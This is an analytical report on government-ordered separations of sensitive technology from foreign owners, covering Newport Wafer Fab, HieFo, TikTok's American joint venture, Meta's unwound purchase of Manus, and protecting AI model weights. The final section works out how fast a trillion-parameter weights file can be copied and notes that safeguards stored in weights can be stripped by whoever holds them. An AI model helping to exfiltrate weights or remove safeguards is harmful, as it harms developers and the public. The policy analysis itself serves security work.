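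Newport Wafer Fab, the Welsh chip factory, is an example of a separation ordered after closing. Nexperia had been a customer and minority shareholder since 2019, and it took full ownership in July 2021, six months before the Act came into force. The government ordered it to sell in November 2022, 16 months after the takeover. Vishay, an American chipmaker, agreed to buy the factory for $177 million in November 2023 and completed the purchase in March 2024, almost 16 months after the order.

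In that time Nexperia could have learned how the factory ran its processes, what its machines could do, which customers it served and which engineers were best. It could have learned some of this as a customer and shareholder even if the government had blocked the takeover. There is no public evidence that Nexperia misused any of this knowledge.

The government's published reasons mostly concerned future risks. Ministers worried that Nexperia might restart work on compound semiconductors, which have military uses, and that the site would give it access to expertise in South Wales's cluster of chip companies. A sale could still deal with both risks, because the work had not restarted and Nexperia would lose its base in the cluster. If ministers had worried about a design already in the factory's files, a sale 32 months after the takeover would have achieved much less.

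### Emcore and HieFo

Emcore, a New Jersey company that made sensors for aerospace and defence, also had a chip business in Alhambra, California. The chips used indium phosphide, a material suited to lasers that send data through optical fibre. Emcore had decided to close the business and idled the factory. On 30 April 2024 it sold the equipment, designs, contracts and inventory to HieFo, a new company, for $2.92 million.

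HieFo's founders already knew the technology. Genzao Zhang had been EMCORE's vice-president of engineering and Harry Moore a senior sales director, according to The Straits Times' *Trump blocks chips deal, cites security, China-related concerns*. EMCORE described the sale as a management buyout and sublet buildings on its site to HieFo. HieFo hired the original scientists and engineers and restarted production that August. It said it had inherited more than four decades of expertise, according to PIC Magazine's *HieFo indium phosphide fab resumes production*.

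HieFo did not file with CFIUS until the team that looks for unreported deals had investigated the purchase. The Treasury Department's *Statement on the President's Decision Ordering the Divestment of Interests* identifies the risks as access to Emcore's intellectual property, know-how and expertise, and the diversion of chips away from the United States. According to EMCORE's *A Brief Update Regarding Recent Headlines*, HieFo could not resolve concerns about its ownership and control. On 2 January 2026, President Trump ordered HieFo to sell what it had bought, on the ground that a Chinese citizen, whom the order does not name, controlled the company.

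The terms, set out in the White House's *Regarding the Acquisition of Certain Assets of EMCORE Corporation by HieFo Corporation*, show what American officials ask for when they have to unpick a finished deal:

1. HieFo had 180 days to sell everything it had bought, wherever it was.
2. From the first day, it could not give anyone outside its own staff access to the business, its technical information or its US facilities without written approval.
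3. Every week it had to certify that it was complying and describe its progress towards a sale.
4. It had to tell CFIUS who the buyer was and then wait 30 days for any objection. CFIUS could consider whether the buyer had family, financial or employment ties to HieFo.
5. After the sale, it had to certify that it and its affiliates had destroyed or handed over all copies of the intellectual property. CFIUS could order an audit at no cost to itself.
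6. CFIUS then had 90 days to finish verifying the sale. Its staff could inspect records and computer systems and interview employees, but the right to enter premises covered only those in the United States.

Two months later Semtech (2026), an American chipmaker, announced that it had bought HieFo itself for about $34 million, after CFIUS raised no objection. Semtech planned to hire more people at Alhambra and expand production there for data centres. The sale dealt well with the supply risk because the factory and its output now belong to an American company.

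The order could do much less about know-how. By the time it was issued, HieFo had held the designs for 20 months, and its owner could have seen all of them, along with production records, test results and customers' requirements. The ban on access exempted HieFo's own staff because somebody had to run the factory, so it would not by itself have shut out an owner who worked there. The founders had also learned much of the technology as Emcore employees, before there was a foreign purchase to review. The Treasury's statement refers only to "potential access", and no public evidence shows that anyone sent the designs abroad.

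If the parties had filed in 2024, CFIUS could have cleared the deal with conditions, or barred the Chinese owner from accessing the technology while it decided. It might also have found that nobody else wanted the factory Emcore was closing. The demand for data-centre chips that made HieFo worth $34 million in 2026 had not yet led Emcore to keep the business open.

### What officials cannot recover

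An order can ban engineers from using the trade secrets they remember, but it is hard to distinguish a secret from ordinary skill. For example, an engineer who has seen which methods failed can avoid them at the next company without copying any files.

Officials also have little power abroad. HieFo's duty to destroy copies applied to its affiliates everywhere, but if an affiliate had kept a copy on a server in another country, American officials would have needed cooperation from the company or that country to inspect it. Proving that a file has been deleted is difficult even in a building that inspectors can enter. British orders can cover conduct abroad only if the person or company has a link to the UK, such as nationality, residence or doing business there.

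Relying on companies' own reports may matter most for a carve-out. A security officer can report a careless email because carelessness leaves traces and the company gains credit for disclosing it. But a company that takes secrets on purpose has every reason to hide this from the officer. Self-reporting is therefore useful for catching accidents but poor at catching espionage, the risk that made officials worry about the buyer.

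**Interim orders** partly address this by cutting off access while CFIUS reviews a deal that has already closed. But CFIUS can issue them only for deals it knows about. In 2025 it found thousands of potential unreported transactions, investigated 90 and requested filings in nine cases. Companies can also violate interim orders. In 2019 CFIUS fined one company $750,000 for failing to restrict and monitor access to protected data as a 2018 order required.

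Export law reaches further than a mitigation agreement. American rules on controlled technology still apply after it leaves the country, and sharing it with a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison. An engineer in the camera factory who passed on a controlled sensor design would therefore risk prison as well as a fine for his employer, and so would the person who asked for it, if American courts could ever reach them. But the rules cover only listed or otherwise restricted technology, prosecutors must prove intent, and many governments will not extradite their own citizens.

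The threat of a forced sale is a weaker deterrent than it sounds. HieFo's owners received more than 11 times what the company had paid Emcore, partly because they had restarted the factory and partly because the market had boomed. Nexperia also sold Newport for much more than the £63 million it had reportedly paid, after investing in it. Forced sellers can lose money, as LetterOne claims it did with Upp, but a buyer that wanted only the technology could accept a loss in exchange for the time it had to study it.

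The threat of a forced sale works better on a buyer that wants to keep what it bought. If the electronics group depended on Larkfield's camera factory for its own products, it would have a reason to keep its engineers away from the sensors. That gives officials some leverage after a partial clearance that they would not have after a block, but only while the group values the factory more than the secrets and someone would notice a breach.

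## Can a recommendation algorithm be separated from its original owner?

In most of the deals described so far, the company could separate its sensitive unit and still have something to sell. TikTok is harder to divide because its most sensitive part, the recommendation algorithm, is also the main reason people use the app. The algorithm picks each video by predicting what the viewer will want to watch. American officials feared that the Chinese government could use TikTok's parent, ByteDance, to collect data on Americans and to promote or bury videos without viewers noticing.

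The US government has been trying to separate TikTok's American app from ByteDance since 2019. The dispute has produced court rulings, sworn declarations and a whistleblower's account, so outsiders know more about this separation effort than about almost any other.

### The investment review and the 2024 law

CFIUS could review TikTok because ByteDance had bought musical.ly, which it relaunched in the United States as TikTok in 2018. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, described what followed in *TikTok Inc. and ByteDance Ltd. v. Merrick B. Garland* (2024). CFIUS sent ByteDance a questionnaire in 2019. On 1 August 2020 it concluded that TikTok could not resolve CFIUS's concerns and referred the deal to the President. Two weeks later, President Trump ordered ByteDance to divest any "assets or property" that supported its operation of TikTok in the United States. TikTok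 sued, and in February 2021 the court paused the case while the company negotiated with the Biden administration.

The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which President Biden signed on 24 April 2024, names ByteDance and TikTok in its text and, unlike an investment review, does not depend on a foreign purchase. It bans app stores from distributing TikTok and hosting companies from running it, with fines of up to $5,000 per American user. The ban ends only with a "qualified divestiture", which requires the President to determine that a foreign adversary no longer controls the app and that its American operations have no "operational relationship" with ByteDance. Such a relationship includes "any cooperation with respect to the operation of a content recommendation algorithm" and any agreement to share data.

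CFIUS can accept any condition that is effective and verifiable, so it could in principle approve an arrangement in which ByteDance kept writing TikTok's code under supervision. The 2024 law, however, requires the two companies to stop cooperating on the algorithm, even under supervision.

### Project Texas

ByteDance proposed a ring-fence that became known as Project Texas. The company sent the government its last version in August 2022, after at least 14 meetings or calls, nine written presentations and 15 email exchanges.

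A new subsidiary, TikTok U.S. Data Security (USDS), would have run the sensitive operations, and the government would have approved its key managers. Oracle, the American cloud company, would have stored the data in the United States and inspected the source code, including that of the recommendation engine. Oracle would have had 180 days to finish its first review.

The proposal sorted data into three classes. Protected data, such as passwords and other personal information, could reach ByteDance only under limited-access rules. Public data, such as posted videos, and "excepted" data could go to ByteDance freely. Excepted data included certain defined fields, encrypted usernames and phone numbers, and anything users had agreed to share.

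The government would also have had the right to shut the platform down. TikTok called this a "kill switch" and said no CFIUS agreement had ever included a remedy of that size. But the government could have used it only in cases such as TikTok running unreviewed code or breaking the rules on protected data. It could not have shut the app down simply because intelligence agencies had become more worried.

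TikTok put parts of the plan into effect without an agreement. It moved the American platform into Oracle's cloud and made USDS responsible for deploying the recommendation engine there. USDS also had to approve any decision to promote or demote a video in the United States.

### Why the government refused

The government mainly objected that some data on American users would still go to China and that ByteDance's executives would still direct TikTok's American business. It also did not trust ByteDance to comply and doubted its own ability to detect violations. It predicted that USDS staff would give in to pressure from China even if they recognised it. Former employees had already disclosed that staff shared American data on internal messaging systems that ByteDance employees in China could read.

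TikTok and the government disagreed about what a code review could achieve. TikTok argued that Oracle could speed up the review with standard industry methods. The government did not dispute this, but after long technical discussions with Oracle, officials doubted that the review would be adequate. They added that even if Oracle could verify every line of code, China could exert influence through the app's commercial features, which a code review would not catch.

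Engineers also kept changing the code. TikTok's own witnesses said that ByteDance would remain "completely in control" of developing it, including the recommendation engine, and that some of the work would continue in China. TikTok objected that the engine was no longer "based in China" because it ran in Oracle's cloud, but the judges were not persuaded.

The ruling does not prove that Project Texas would have failed. The government acknowledged that it had no specific intelligence showing that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States. It relied on ByteDance's conduct in other countries and on Chinese laws that require companies to help the intelligence services. The judges accepted that TikTok's measures would provide some protection, but deferred to the government's view that it was insufficient. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, relying on the risk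 to data rather than the risk of manipulation.

TikTok had an interest in saying that a complete separation was impossible, because it was challenging the divestiture law in court. In May 2024 it told the appeals court that a new team of engineers would need years to learn the code well enough to maintain it, and would also need ByteDance's software tools, which TikTok said the law prohibited. Critics now cite this argument as evidence against the eventual deal.

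### The joint venture

The law took effect on 19 January 2025 without a sale. President Trump put off enforcement five times, although the law allows only one extension, of up to 90 days. In September 2025 he approved a framework for a deal, and on 22 January 2026 a new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, announced that the deal was done.

| Owner | Share |
|---|---|
| Oracle | 15% |
| Silver Lake, an American private equity firm | 15% |
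| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm | 15% |
| ByteDance | 19.9% |
| Affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors | 30.1% |
| Others, including the family office of the computer maker Michael Dell | About 5% |

ByteDance owns just under 20% of the venture, and the 2024 law treats a company as foreign-controlled at 20%. ByteDance and affiliates of its investors together own half, though some of those investors, such as Susquehanna and General Atlantic, are American. Americans hold a majority of seats on the board, which also includes Shou Chew, chief executive of ByteDance's global TikTok business.

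The joint venture controls American users' data, moderates content and retrains the recommendation algorithm on American data. Oracle hosts the data and the system. Under Project Texas, Oracle would have been an outside inspector, but it now also owns part of the company it helps to secure. ByteDance's American subsidiaries still handle advertising, e-commerce, marketing and the links between the American app and the rest of TikTok. These include the kind of commercial features that the government had said a code review could not make safe.

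The venture differs from Project Texas mainly in its ownership and board. Oracle's cloud and the USDS organisation already existed, and the venture still runs on an algorithm that belongs to ByteDance.

The buyers paid about $14 billion, while analysts had valued the American business at $40 billion to $50 billion. Opponents of the deal see the low price as a favour to the President's allies. But buyers would also pay less for a business that has to license its most important technology. The public record does not show how much of the discount each explanation accounts for.

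### What retraining replaces

News reports often refer to "the algorithm" as if it were one object. TikTok's recommendation engine first gathers a pool of candidate videos for a viewer. Machine-learning models then score the videos and rank them by how much they are likely to appeal to that person. Engineers have to write the software that does this, and the models have to learn from records of what people watched. Retraining affects only some of the result:

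| Part | What it is | Does retraining on American data replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The design of the models, including what information they use and how they combine it | No |
| Training code | The programs that turn viewing records into a working model, including the choice of goal, such as longer viewing | No |
| Learned parameters | The numbers a model acquires in training, which determine how it scores each video | Yes, if training starts from scratch, but only partly if it starts from ByteDance's numbers |
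| Updates | New parameters as tastes change, and new code as engineers fix and improve the system | It supplies new parameters but no new code |

The joint venture has said it will "retrain, test, and update" the algorithm, which could mean training from scratch or continuing from ByteDance's parameters. Training from scratch would remove any preference ByteDance had trained into the old parameters. Continuing from them is cheaper and usually gives good results sooner, but traces of the old training can survive.

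Even a model trained from scratch can reproduce some of the old one's choices, because American viewing records show how people reacted to videos that ByteDance's system picked for them. If that system rarely showed videos on some topic, the records contain little evidence that anyone would have watched them, and a new model may rank them low as well. Engineers can correct for this by showing some viewers videos that the new model would not have picked and training it on their responses. The effect should fade as new records replace old ones.

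Retraining does not remove a preference that engineers have written into code. A programmer could exclude certain videos before any model scores them, or raise or lower their scores afterwards. TikTok already has rules for promoting videos, which it calls "heating", and for filtering them. To find a hidden rule, someone has to read the code and each new version of it. A hidden preference is less likely to be in the model's architecture, because the same architecture can learn almost any preferences, depending on its training data.

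In the long run, updates to the algorithm matter most. New videos and trends appear every day, so a recommendation model soon gets worse if it is not retrained. The joint venture can update the model's parameters itself if it has working training code. But if ByteDance's engineers write the next version of that code, the venture must trust it, inspect it or do without it. Doing without it would gradually make the American app different from the one used elsewhere, even though the two have to exchange videos.

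Retraining also does not improve data security, the concern the Supreme Court relied on, because that depends on who can read the records in Oracle's cloud. A model trained on those records might itself be sensitive, since its parameters reflect what millions of Americans like to watch. ByteDance could learn from the model if the venture had to send its improvements back.

### What is known about the licence

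ByteDance still owns the algorithm and licenses it to the joint venture. This is the opposite of the Alstom deal, where the state held the patents, and it resembles the riskier version of Larkfield's licence, in which the foreign group owns the technology.

Accounts differ on who maintains the system. When President Trump approved the framework in September 2025, he said the deal would give the venture control of the "operation of the algorithms and code." Opponents suing over the deal say the venture has too few engineers and relies on ByteDance's staff to maintain and develop the app. Leerssen (2026) points out in *Should Europe Replicate the US TikTok Deal?* that the companies have not disclosed key details, so outsiders cannot determine how independent the venture is.

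Both accounts could be partly true, because they may refer to different parts of the system. The venture could retrain the models every day on Oracle's machines while ByteDance's engineers wrote the training code. To judge the separation, an outsider would need to know whether the venture has the complete source code or only a running copy, and whether it may change that code. They would also need to know whether ByteDance can end the licence and whether it receives the venture's improvements.

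The sale also needed approval under Chinese law, and President Trump thanked President Xi for giving it. A licence may have been easier for China to approve than a transfer of ownership, though neither government has published its reasoning.

### The Justice Department's opinion

The most favourable official assessment came from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. The White House had asked whether federal employees could use TikTok on their work devices, which a December 2022 law prohibited. The office's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (16 July 2026) concluded that they could, stating that ByteDance's remaining stake "makes no practical difference".

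The 2022 law covers TikTok and any successor "developed or provided" by ByteDance or by an entity it owns. The lawyers read "owned" to mean a controlling stake, partly because nobody normally says that a small investor owns Meta. They also noted that the 2024 law allows foreign stakes below 20%. ByteDance could not outvote the other owners or undo their security rules, so in the lawyers' view it did not own the venture.

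They also had to show that ByteDance had not developed the current app. They argued that it would be inaccurate to attribute the current codebase to ByteDance because the venture was retraining, testing and updating the recommendation algorithm, the most critical software component.

Retraining alone does not show that the venture developed the algorithm, because it changes the parameters but not the code. If the venture's engineers are also rewriting the code, the argument is much stronger, but the opinion contains no evidence of how much they have rewritten.

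The point about voting rights is more convincing, but votes are only one source of influence. In 2024 the government worried mostly about who wrote the code, where data went and how closely the American managers worked with ByteDance. A shareholder with no votes could still have influence if the company depended on the shareholder's engineers.

The lawyers took their facts from a letter of 6 March 2026 by the joint venture's own general counsel. She wrote that ByteDance's staff and systems could not directly access data in Oracle's environment, and that outside experts audited the security programme. The lawyers accepted that their reading of "owned" could be questioned if the facts turned out differently. They did not independently examine whether ByteDance and the venture still had an operational relationship that the 2024 law forbids.

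Within a month, the White House budget director acted on the Justice Department's opinion by withdrawing the guidance that had kept TikTok off federal devices (Vought, 2026, *Rescission of M-23-13*). The opinion had left each agency free to keep its own ban.

### The critics and the lawsuit

Critics who otherwise disagree have attacked the deal. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Ignoring the TikTok divestment law remains Trump’s biggest abuse of power* (2026) argued that it was not the clean break Congress had required. Masnick (2026), in *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again*, considered the original fears a moral panic and noted that users never had to switch from the app that officials had called a security nightmare.

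Two software engineers who own shares in Alphabet and Meta, TikTok's competitors, sued the President and the Attorney General in March 2026. A former ByteDance employee joined them under a pseudonym. In the *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026), their lawyer, Brendan Ballou, sets out the employee's account of the company after the deal:

- ByteDance supplies legal, human resources, privacy, audit and export control staff, as well as software for work such as expenses and personnel records.
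- The venture's data scientists are mostly new, and ByteDance staff, including some in China, help them write the queries that search American user data.
- The results often go back to ByteDance for testing and debugging, which gives it aggregated data on American users.
- The two companies jointly approve new features, including one that collects users' precise location by GPS.

No court has tested these claims, and the employee has something to gain. He lost his job and says the deal reduced the value of his ByteDance shares. But his account does not necessarily contradict the general counsel's letter. She ruled out direct access by ByteDance, while he describes the venture's own staff running the searches and passing on the results. If both are right, the restriction works as written, but information still reaches ByteDance.

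Other allegations rest on public facts. Apple and Google both listed TikTok Pte. Ltd., a ByteDance subsidiary, as the publisher of the American app, and the app had the same identification number in Apple's American store as in Russia, Iraq and Pakistan. This suggests that ByteDance has a role in the software that reaches American phones. It is weak evidence about the recommendation models, which run on Oracle's servers and could differ between countries even if the app were identical.

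The government has not yet had to answer on the substance. It argued that the lawsuit came too late, because the President made his decision in September 2025 and the law allows 90 days for a challenge. It also argued that the shareholders had no right to sue over an indirect loss. The petitioners replied that the decision became final only when the deal closed in January. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*, the court referred these questions on 20 July to the judges who will hear the case, and the case was still open in November. If the government wins on either point, the court may never decide whether the venture is really separate.

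### Shared tools and questions from Congress

On 9 October 2026, Politico reported that American TikTok employees still worked regularly with ByteDance's international teams. According to menow.fr's French summary of the report, *TikTok vendu aux Américains* (2026), the teams cooperated on new features, video moderation and the detection of dangerous content, and communicated through Lark, ByteDance's workplace messaging app. It also reports that employees were told not to send sensitive information through certain internal tools.

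The report did not show that Chinese authorities had access to American data or controlled the recommendations, but it makes the claim of independence harder to accept. The government's evidence in 2024 included staff messages on ByteDance's internal systems, and in 2026 part of the protection against the same problem was an instruction to employees. Cooperation on moderation also has a benefit, since a dangerous video that appears in one country soon appears in others. The 2024 law makes no exception for useful cooperation, though it leaves the President to determine whether a deal qualifies.

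Congress has had trouble getting answers. Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters in July that the venture's security chief would appear before a House committee on 15 September. But Kommersant (2026), a Russian newspaper citing the American news site The Information, wrote that the company had unexpectedly withdrawn him from a planned session, which the newspaper dated to August. TikTok is now due at a public roundtable on 15 December 2026, where members of a House select committee plan to ask about Chinese influence on the algorithm and the protection of American data.

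Some European politicians already want to copy the arrangement. On 18 November, Germany and Austria announced a plan to buy TikTok's European business, and Germany's culture minister spoke of a consortium investing about €25 billion for 75% to 80% of the shares. TikTok called the plan "nonsense". Leerssen notes that Europe has no law like the American one that could force a sale. A European venture on the American model would presumably license the same algorithm and retrain it on European data. Unless it also hired engineers who could take over the code, it would depend on ByteDance for every new version.

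## What did the forced separation of Manus from Meta show?

Manus makes an AI agent that plans and carries out tasks such as research with little human help. Meta, the American owner of Facebook and Instagram, bought the company in December 2025. Four months later, China ordered the parties to undo the purchase, and by September 2026 Manus was running independently again. In the TikTok dispute, by contrast, the United States tried to separate an American app from its Chinese owner.

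The forced separation was a full reversal, not a carve-out, and there are no reports that Meta kept any part of Manus. It is relevant to carve-outs as a rare test of how much a government can get back after a buyer has started to absorb a technology company.

### Why China claimed authority over a Singapore company

On paper, Meta's purchase of Manus was a deal between companies from two foreign countries. Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd. of Singapore operated Manus, and by December 2025 it reported 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco.

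A legal analysis published by Chambers traces Manus to Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, a company set up in April 2022 whose engineers reportedly built the early version. Xiao Hong, the main founder, still held 28% of that company in early 2025. Manus launched that March, raised $75 million in a round led by the American venture fund Benchmark, and moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore in the middle of the year.

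China's review law covers "indirect" foreign investment in China as well as direct investment. The Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, in Zhong Lun's *Steering the Ship*, explains how this could reach a sale in Singapore:

1. Manus's algorithms, data, research team and operating experience were the assets of a Chinese business.
2. Moving them abroad required registration of the outbound investment, a technology export licence and a security assessment of the data. The founders did not go through these procedures, so the assets still belonged to a Chinese enterprise.
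3. When Meta bought the Singapore company, a foreign investor gained control of those assets, which made the purchase an indirect investment in China.

On this reading, the sale to Meta called for a security review, but the founders' move to Singapore did not, because a Chinese founder still controlled the business.

The second step is the weakest. On 8 January 2026 the Commerce Ministry announced that it would assess whether the deal complied with the rules on exports, outbound investment and data, but it has not published a finding that anyone broke them. The Chambers analysis notes that the relevant entry in China's list of controlled technologies covers AI interaction tools only if they are designed specifically for Chinese or minority languages. Public materials do not show that Manus's technology falls under that entry.

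If the founders needed no licence, China would have to rely on the broader claim that a business built by Chinese engineers in China remains Chinese wherever it is registered. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) calls this principle "substance over form". Companies cannot easily evade it by moving their headquarters, but it does not make clear to founders when a company stops being Chinese. The United States has also stretched its jurisdiction, as when CFIUS reviewed the Magnachip merger although the company had little left in America.

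The official decision is one sentence long, gives no reasons and cannot be appealed. It refers to the Manus "project" rather than to shares in a particular company, which the Chambers analysis reads as a possible sign that officials looked at the technology and team as a whole.

### From purchase to independence

- **29 December 2025.** Manus announced that it was joining Meta. Press estimates of the price ranged from $2 billion to $3 billion, and the companies never disclosed it.
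- **8 January 2026.** The Commerce Ministry announced its assessment.
- **Late March.** News outlets reported that some Manus executives could not leave China.
- **27 April.** The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's top economic planning agency, announced the prohibition and the order to undo the deal. According to Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026), China had never before publicly confirmed using its investment review to unwind a cross-border AI deal.
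- **Start of June.** Meta closed its internal data systems to Manus and its staff.
- **23–24 August.** Manus deleted some users' data.
- **1 September.** Manus resumed independent operations under its founders.
- **8 October.** Its parent company announced that it had raised more than $500 million.

Chinese officials had no obvious way to inspect Meta's servers in America, but they had leverage over Manus's founders. CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* cites a Financial Times report that China had barred two of them from leaving the country. According to Inc. Russia, which also relayed the Financial Times, officials had summoned them to a meeting and described the sale as an attempt to put China's technological base under foreign control. In August the Financial Times reported that Beijing planned to lift the travel ban because the parties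 were cancelling the deal, according to RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (2026). The public record doesn't show how much the ban influenced Meta's decision to comply.

### What had to be undone

The Decoder's *Meta scrambles to unwind Manus deal as Beijing's deadline looms* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Beijing gave the parties several weeks to restore all Chinese assets and remove any transferred data and technology from Meta's systems. Manus took four months to become independent. Outsiders can confirm only some of the steps, and the evidence for most of the documented ones is Manus's own announcements.

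| What had to be undone | Documented | Reported, mostly from unnamed sources | Not open to outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale of the shares | Manus is independent and has raised new money | Founders and investors bought it back for about $2 billion | The terms, including any rights Meta kept |
| Payments to investors | Nothing | Investors had already received Meta's money, and several planned to join the buyback | How much each one paid |
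| Staff | The founders lead the company | Manus staff had moved into Meta's Singapore offices | Whether anyone stayed with Meta, and what Meta's engineers learned |
| Code in Meta's products | Nothing | Meta told employees to stop using Manus tools | Whether code or designs remain |
| User data | Manus announced the deletion of some data | The two companies stopped sharing data | Whether Meta kept copies |

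Meta had already paid the sellers, so undoing the sale required someone to find the money to buy Manus back. By June, the Chinese internet group Tencent and the investment firms HSG and ZhenFund were planning to do so with other early investors, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). In July, the Financial Times reported that Tencent was in talks to become the largest shareholder, though with a minority stake, and that Benchmark did not plan to take part. Exame's *Sob pressão de Pequim, IA Manus se separa da Meta* (2026) reports that the buyback was completed, citing the news agency AFP.

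The Chinese investment firms Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the October funding round, with Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund also investing, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). The size of Tencent's stake is not public. If Benchmark did stay out, the reversal did not restore the original shareholders, and Manus now has fewer American owners than before Meta bought it. The Business Times also reported that Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, which would have moved it closer to Beijing than before the sale.

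Meta probably sold Manus for less than it was worth. If the reported buyback price is right, Meta got back roughly what it had paid. But Manus's annual revenue had reached almost $500 million by July, according to Inc. Russia, compared with annual recurring revenue of just over $100 million in December. HieFo's owners, by contrast, made a large profit on their forced sale.

A Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Meta starts unwinding Manus deal by splitting operations, data*, describes an internal memo that told Meta's employees to start no new work on Manus and to move existing projects onto Meta's own systems. The memo ended Meta's use of the tool but let it keep the work done with it. According to the Financial Times, Meta had also built Manus into its advertising systems. Removing a program from those systems is routine engineering, but an engineer who has studied how Manus divides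 a task among several AI models can write something similar from memory, and an inspector comparing the two programs might find no copied code.

Manus published more detail about user data than about anything else. Manus' *Service Change Overview* (2026) explains that affected users who had joined before 29 December 2025 generally kept their accounts but lost any task they had created or updated since then. Manus deleted accounts opened after that date, as well as older accounts whose owners had since changed their email address or other details. Users could save a backup first and restore it at any time from 25 August.

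The deletion therefore did not permanently destroy the information. It seems to have been a way to clear out what Manus had collected under Meta's ownership and let users provide it again to an independent company. Manus attributed the deletion to rules in "specific jurisdictions", which it did not name. These may not include China, since Meta had said that Manus would stop operating there. The deletion also does not show whether Meta still has copies.

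### Whether a partial separation could have met Beijing's concern

The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the parties were still discussing concessions before the ban, including the founders' departure. Its account does not explain the terms, but presumably the founders would have left Meta, which would have kept the product without the people who knew best how to develop it.

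Zhou, a lawyer at the Chinese firm JunHe, thinks Beijing was worried about the transfer of AI technology, the movement of data and skilled people, the apparent attempt to avoid Chinese rules, and the boost to an American competitor. The founders' departure would have addressed only some of these concerns, because Meta would still have had the code and about 100 other employees, many of whom presumably knew how the product worked.

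A real carve-out would instead have let Meta buy the brand and the foreign customers while a Chinese-controlled company kept the code and the engineers. But Zhong Lun notes that Meta lacked an agent able to work across its own apps, and Manus had said that part of its team would join Meta. Meta was paying for the technology and the people, so the sensitive part was nearly the whole deal, as it was with Aixtron.

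Chinese reviewers could also have let Meta keep Manus as a ring-fenced business. Geopolitechs' *NDRC's Manus Decision and China's CFIUS* mentions data localisation and operational separation as conditions they can set. Either condition could have limited what Meta learned, but Chinese officials would have had to supervise an American owner in Singapore, and Meta could not have built the agent into its products.

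The most plausible compromise was a smaller deal. According to Zhong Lun, China lets its AI companies license technology abroad and raise foreign money, as long as they keep control of their key technologies. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, cited the view that the risk lay in selling Manus to foreigners "in its entirety". Benchmark had bought a stake and taken a board seat in 2025 without public objection from Beijing. Meta might therefore have bought a minority stake and a licence to run the agent in its apps, with the source code and the engineers staying under Chinese control.

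Even that arrangement might have failed. Bloomberg reported in April that China was considering requiring leading technology companies to get approval before accepting American investment. American officials might also have opposed Meta's dependence on a Chinese-controlled supplier for an important product.

Meta had also promised to separate Manus from China. Its spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Manus would have no remaining Chinese owners and would end its services in China. These steps addressed American worries about Chinese influence, but they also confirmed Beijing's worry that a Chinese company was leaving for good. A separation designed to satisfy one government can provoke another when both claim the same engineers.

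### Separation before and after integration

O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) reports that the deal closed in December and that Meta had already integrated Manus's operations by the time of the order. It compares separating them to unscrambling eggs. Some parts of the company are easier to separate than others. Shares can be sold back, staff can move to another office, and Meta can close its systems to Manus in a day, but Meta's engineers will keep what they learned in the five months before June.

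Officials have more options before a deal closes. In the A123 and MIPS deals, the Chinese-backed buyers never owned the excluded units. China's rules require investors to file before they take control of a business in sensitive fields, including key technologies and important internet services. The rules also let the parties change a deal during the review. There is no public sign that Meta or Manus filed before closing. If they had, Beijing could have negotiated over a minority stake or a licence while Meta still knew little about how the product worked.

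Reversing a deal can still work well in the short period after closing, before the companies integrate. The Commerce Ministry announced its assessment ten days after the sale. If Meta had then kept Manus as a separate company, with its own offices and systems and no shared projects, the April order would mostly have required a transfer of money and shares. But no public Chinese order required the companies to stay apart while officials deliberated, as a CFIUS interim order might have done.

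How much China lost through the delay depends on how much Meta could learn from Manus. When Manus launched, critics questioned whether it was a technical breakthrough or a clever combination of other companies' AI models. If it was a breakthrough, Meta has had a long time to study something valuable. If it was a clever combination, Meta could probably have built something similar without buying the company, and the reversal protected little that was secret.

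Beijing did recover the founders' future work. Meta can no longer direct the team, see its next designs or sell what it builds, and a product like Manus needs constant improvement. Meta's knowledge of Manus will also lose value as newer agents appear. Reversing a deal after integration therefore protects later versions of a technology better than the version the buyer has already studied.

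## Can a carve-out keep model weights from a foreign owner?

Meta's engineers had about five months to learn how Manus worked, and they would still have had to build their own product from what they learned. A company that obtains an AI model's weights, which are its learned parameters, can skip that work. It can run the model, modify it and build products on it without knowing how the developer made it.

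Weights are also easier to take than the assets in earlier deals, such as KUKA's aerospace unit, which only one company at a time could run. Someone can copy a weights file exactly for almost no money, and the owner may not notice because the original stays in place.

### Copying two terabytes

Consider a model with one trillion parameters. Developers commonly store each parameter in two bytes, so the sum runs as follows:

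1. One trillion parameters at two bytes each make two trillion bytes, or 2 terabytes, which fit on a portable drive.
2. A byte has eight bits, so the file has 16 trillion bits.
3. A connection of 10 gigabits a second, which is ordinary in a data centre, carries 10 billion bits each second. The whole file passes in 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes.

Engineers can also shrink the file to half a byte per parameter. The model loses some accuracy, but copying it takes less than seven minutes.

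According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developing a closed model, one whose developer keeps the weights private, costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone who takes the weights avoids that cost and also gets a less restricted product than paying customers do. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), many of the safeguards that limit what a model will do are in the weights, so anyone who has the weights could remove those safeguards.

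The *International AI Safety Report* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. That is only mildly reassuring, because copying a file leaves the original in place, so a theft could go unnoticed.

### What the excluded part would have to include

Suppose Marrowby, another invented American company, has trained a trillion-parameter model. It earns its money from a program that uses the model to check contracts for banks and law firms. A foreign software group offers to buy Marrowby, and CFIUS is willing to let the group own the program but not the model.

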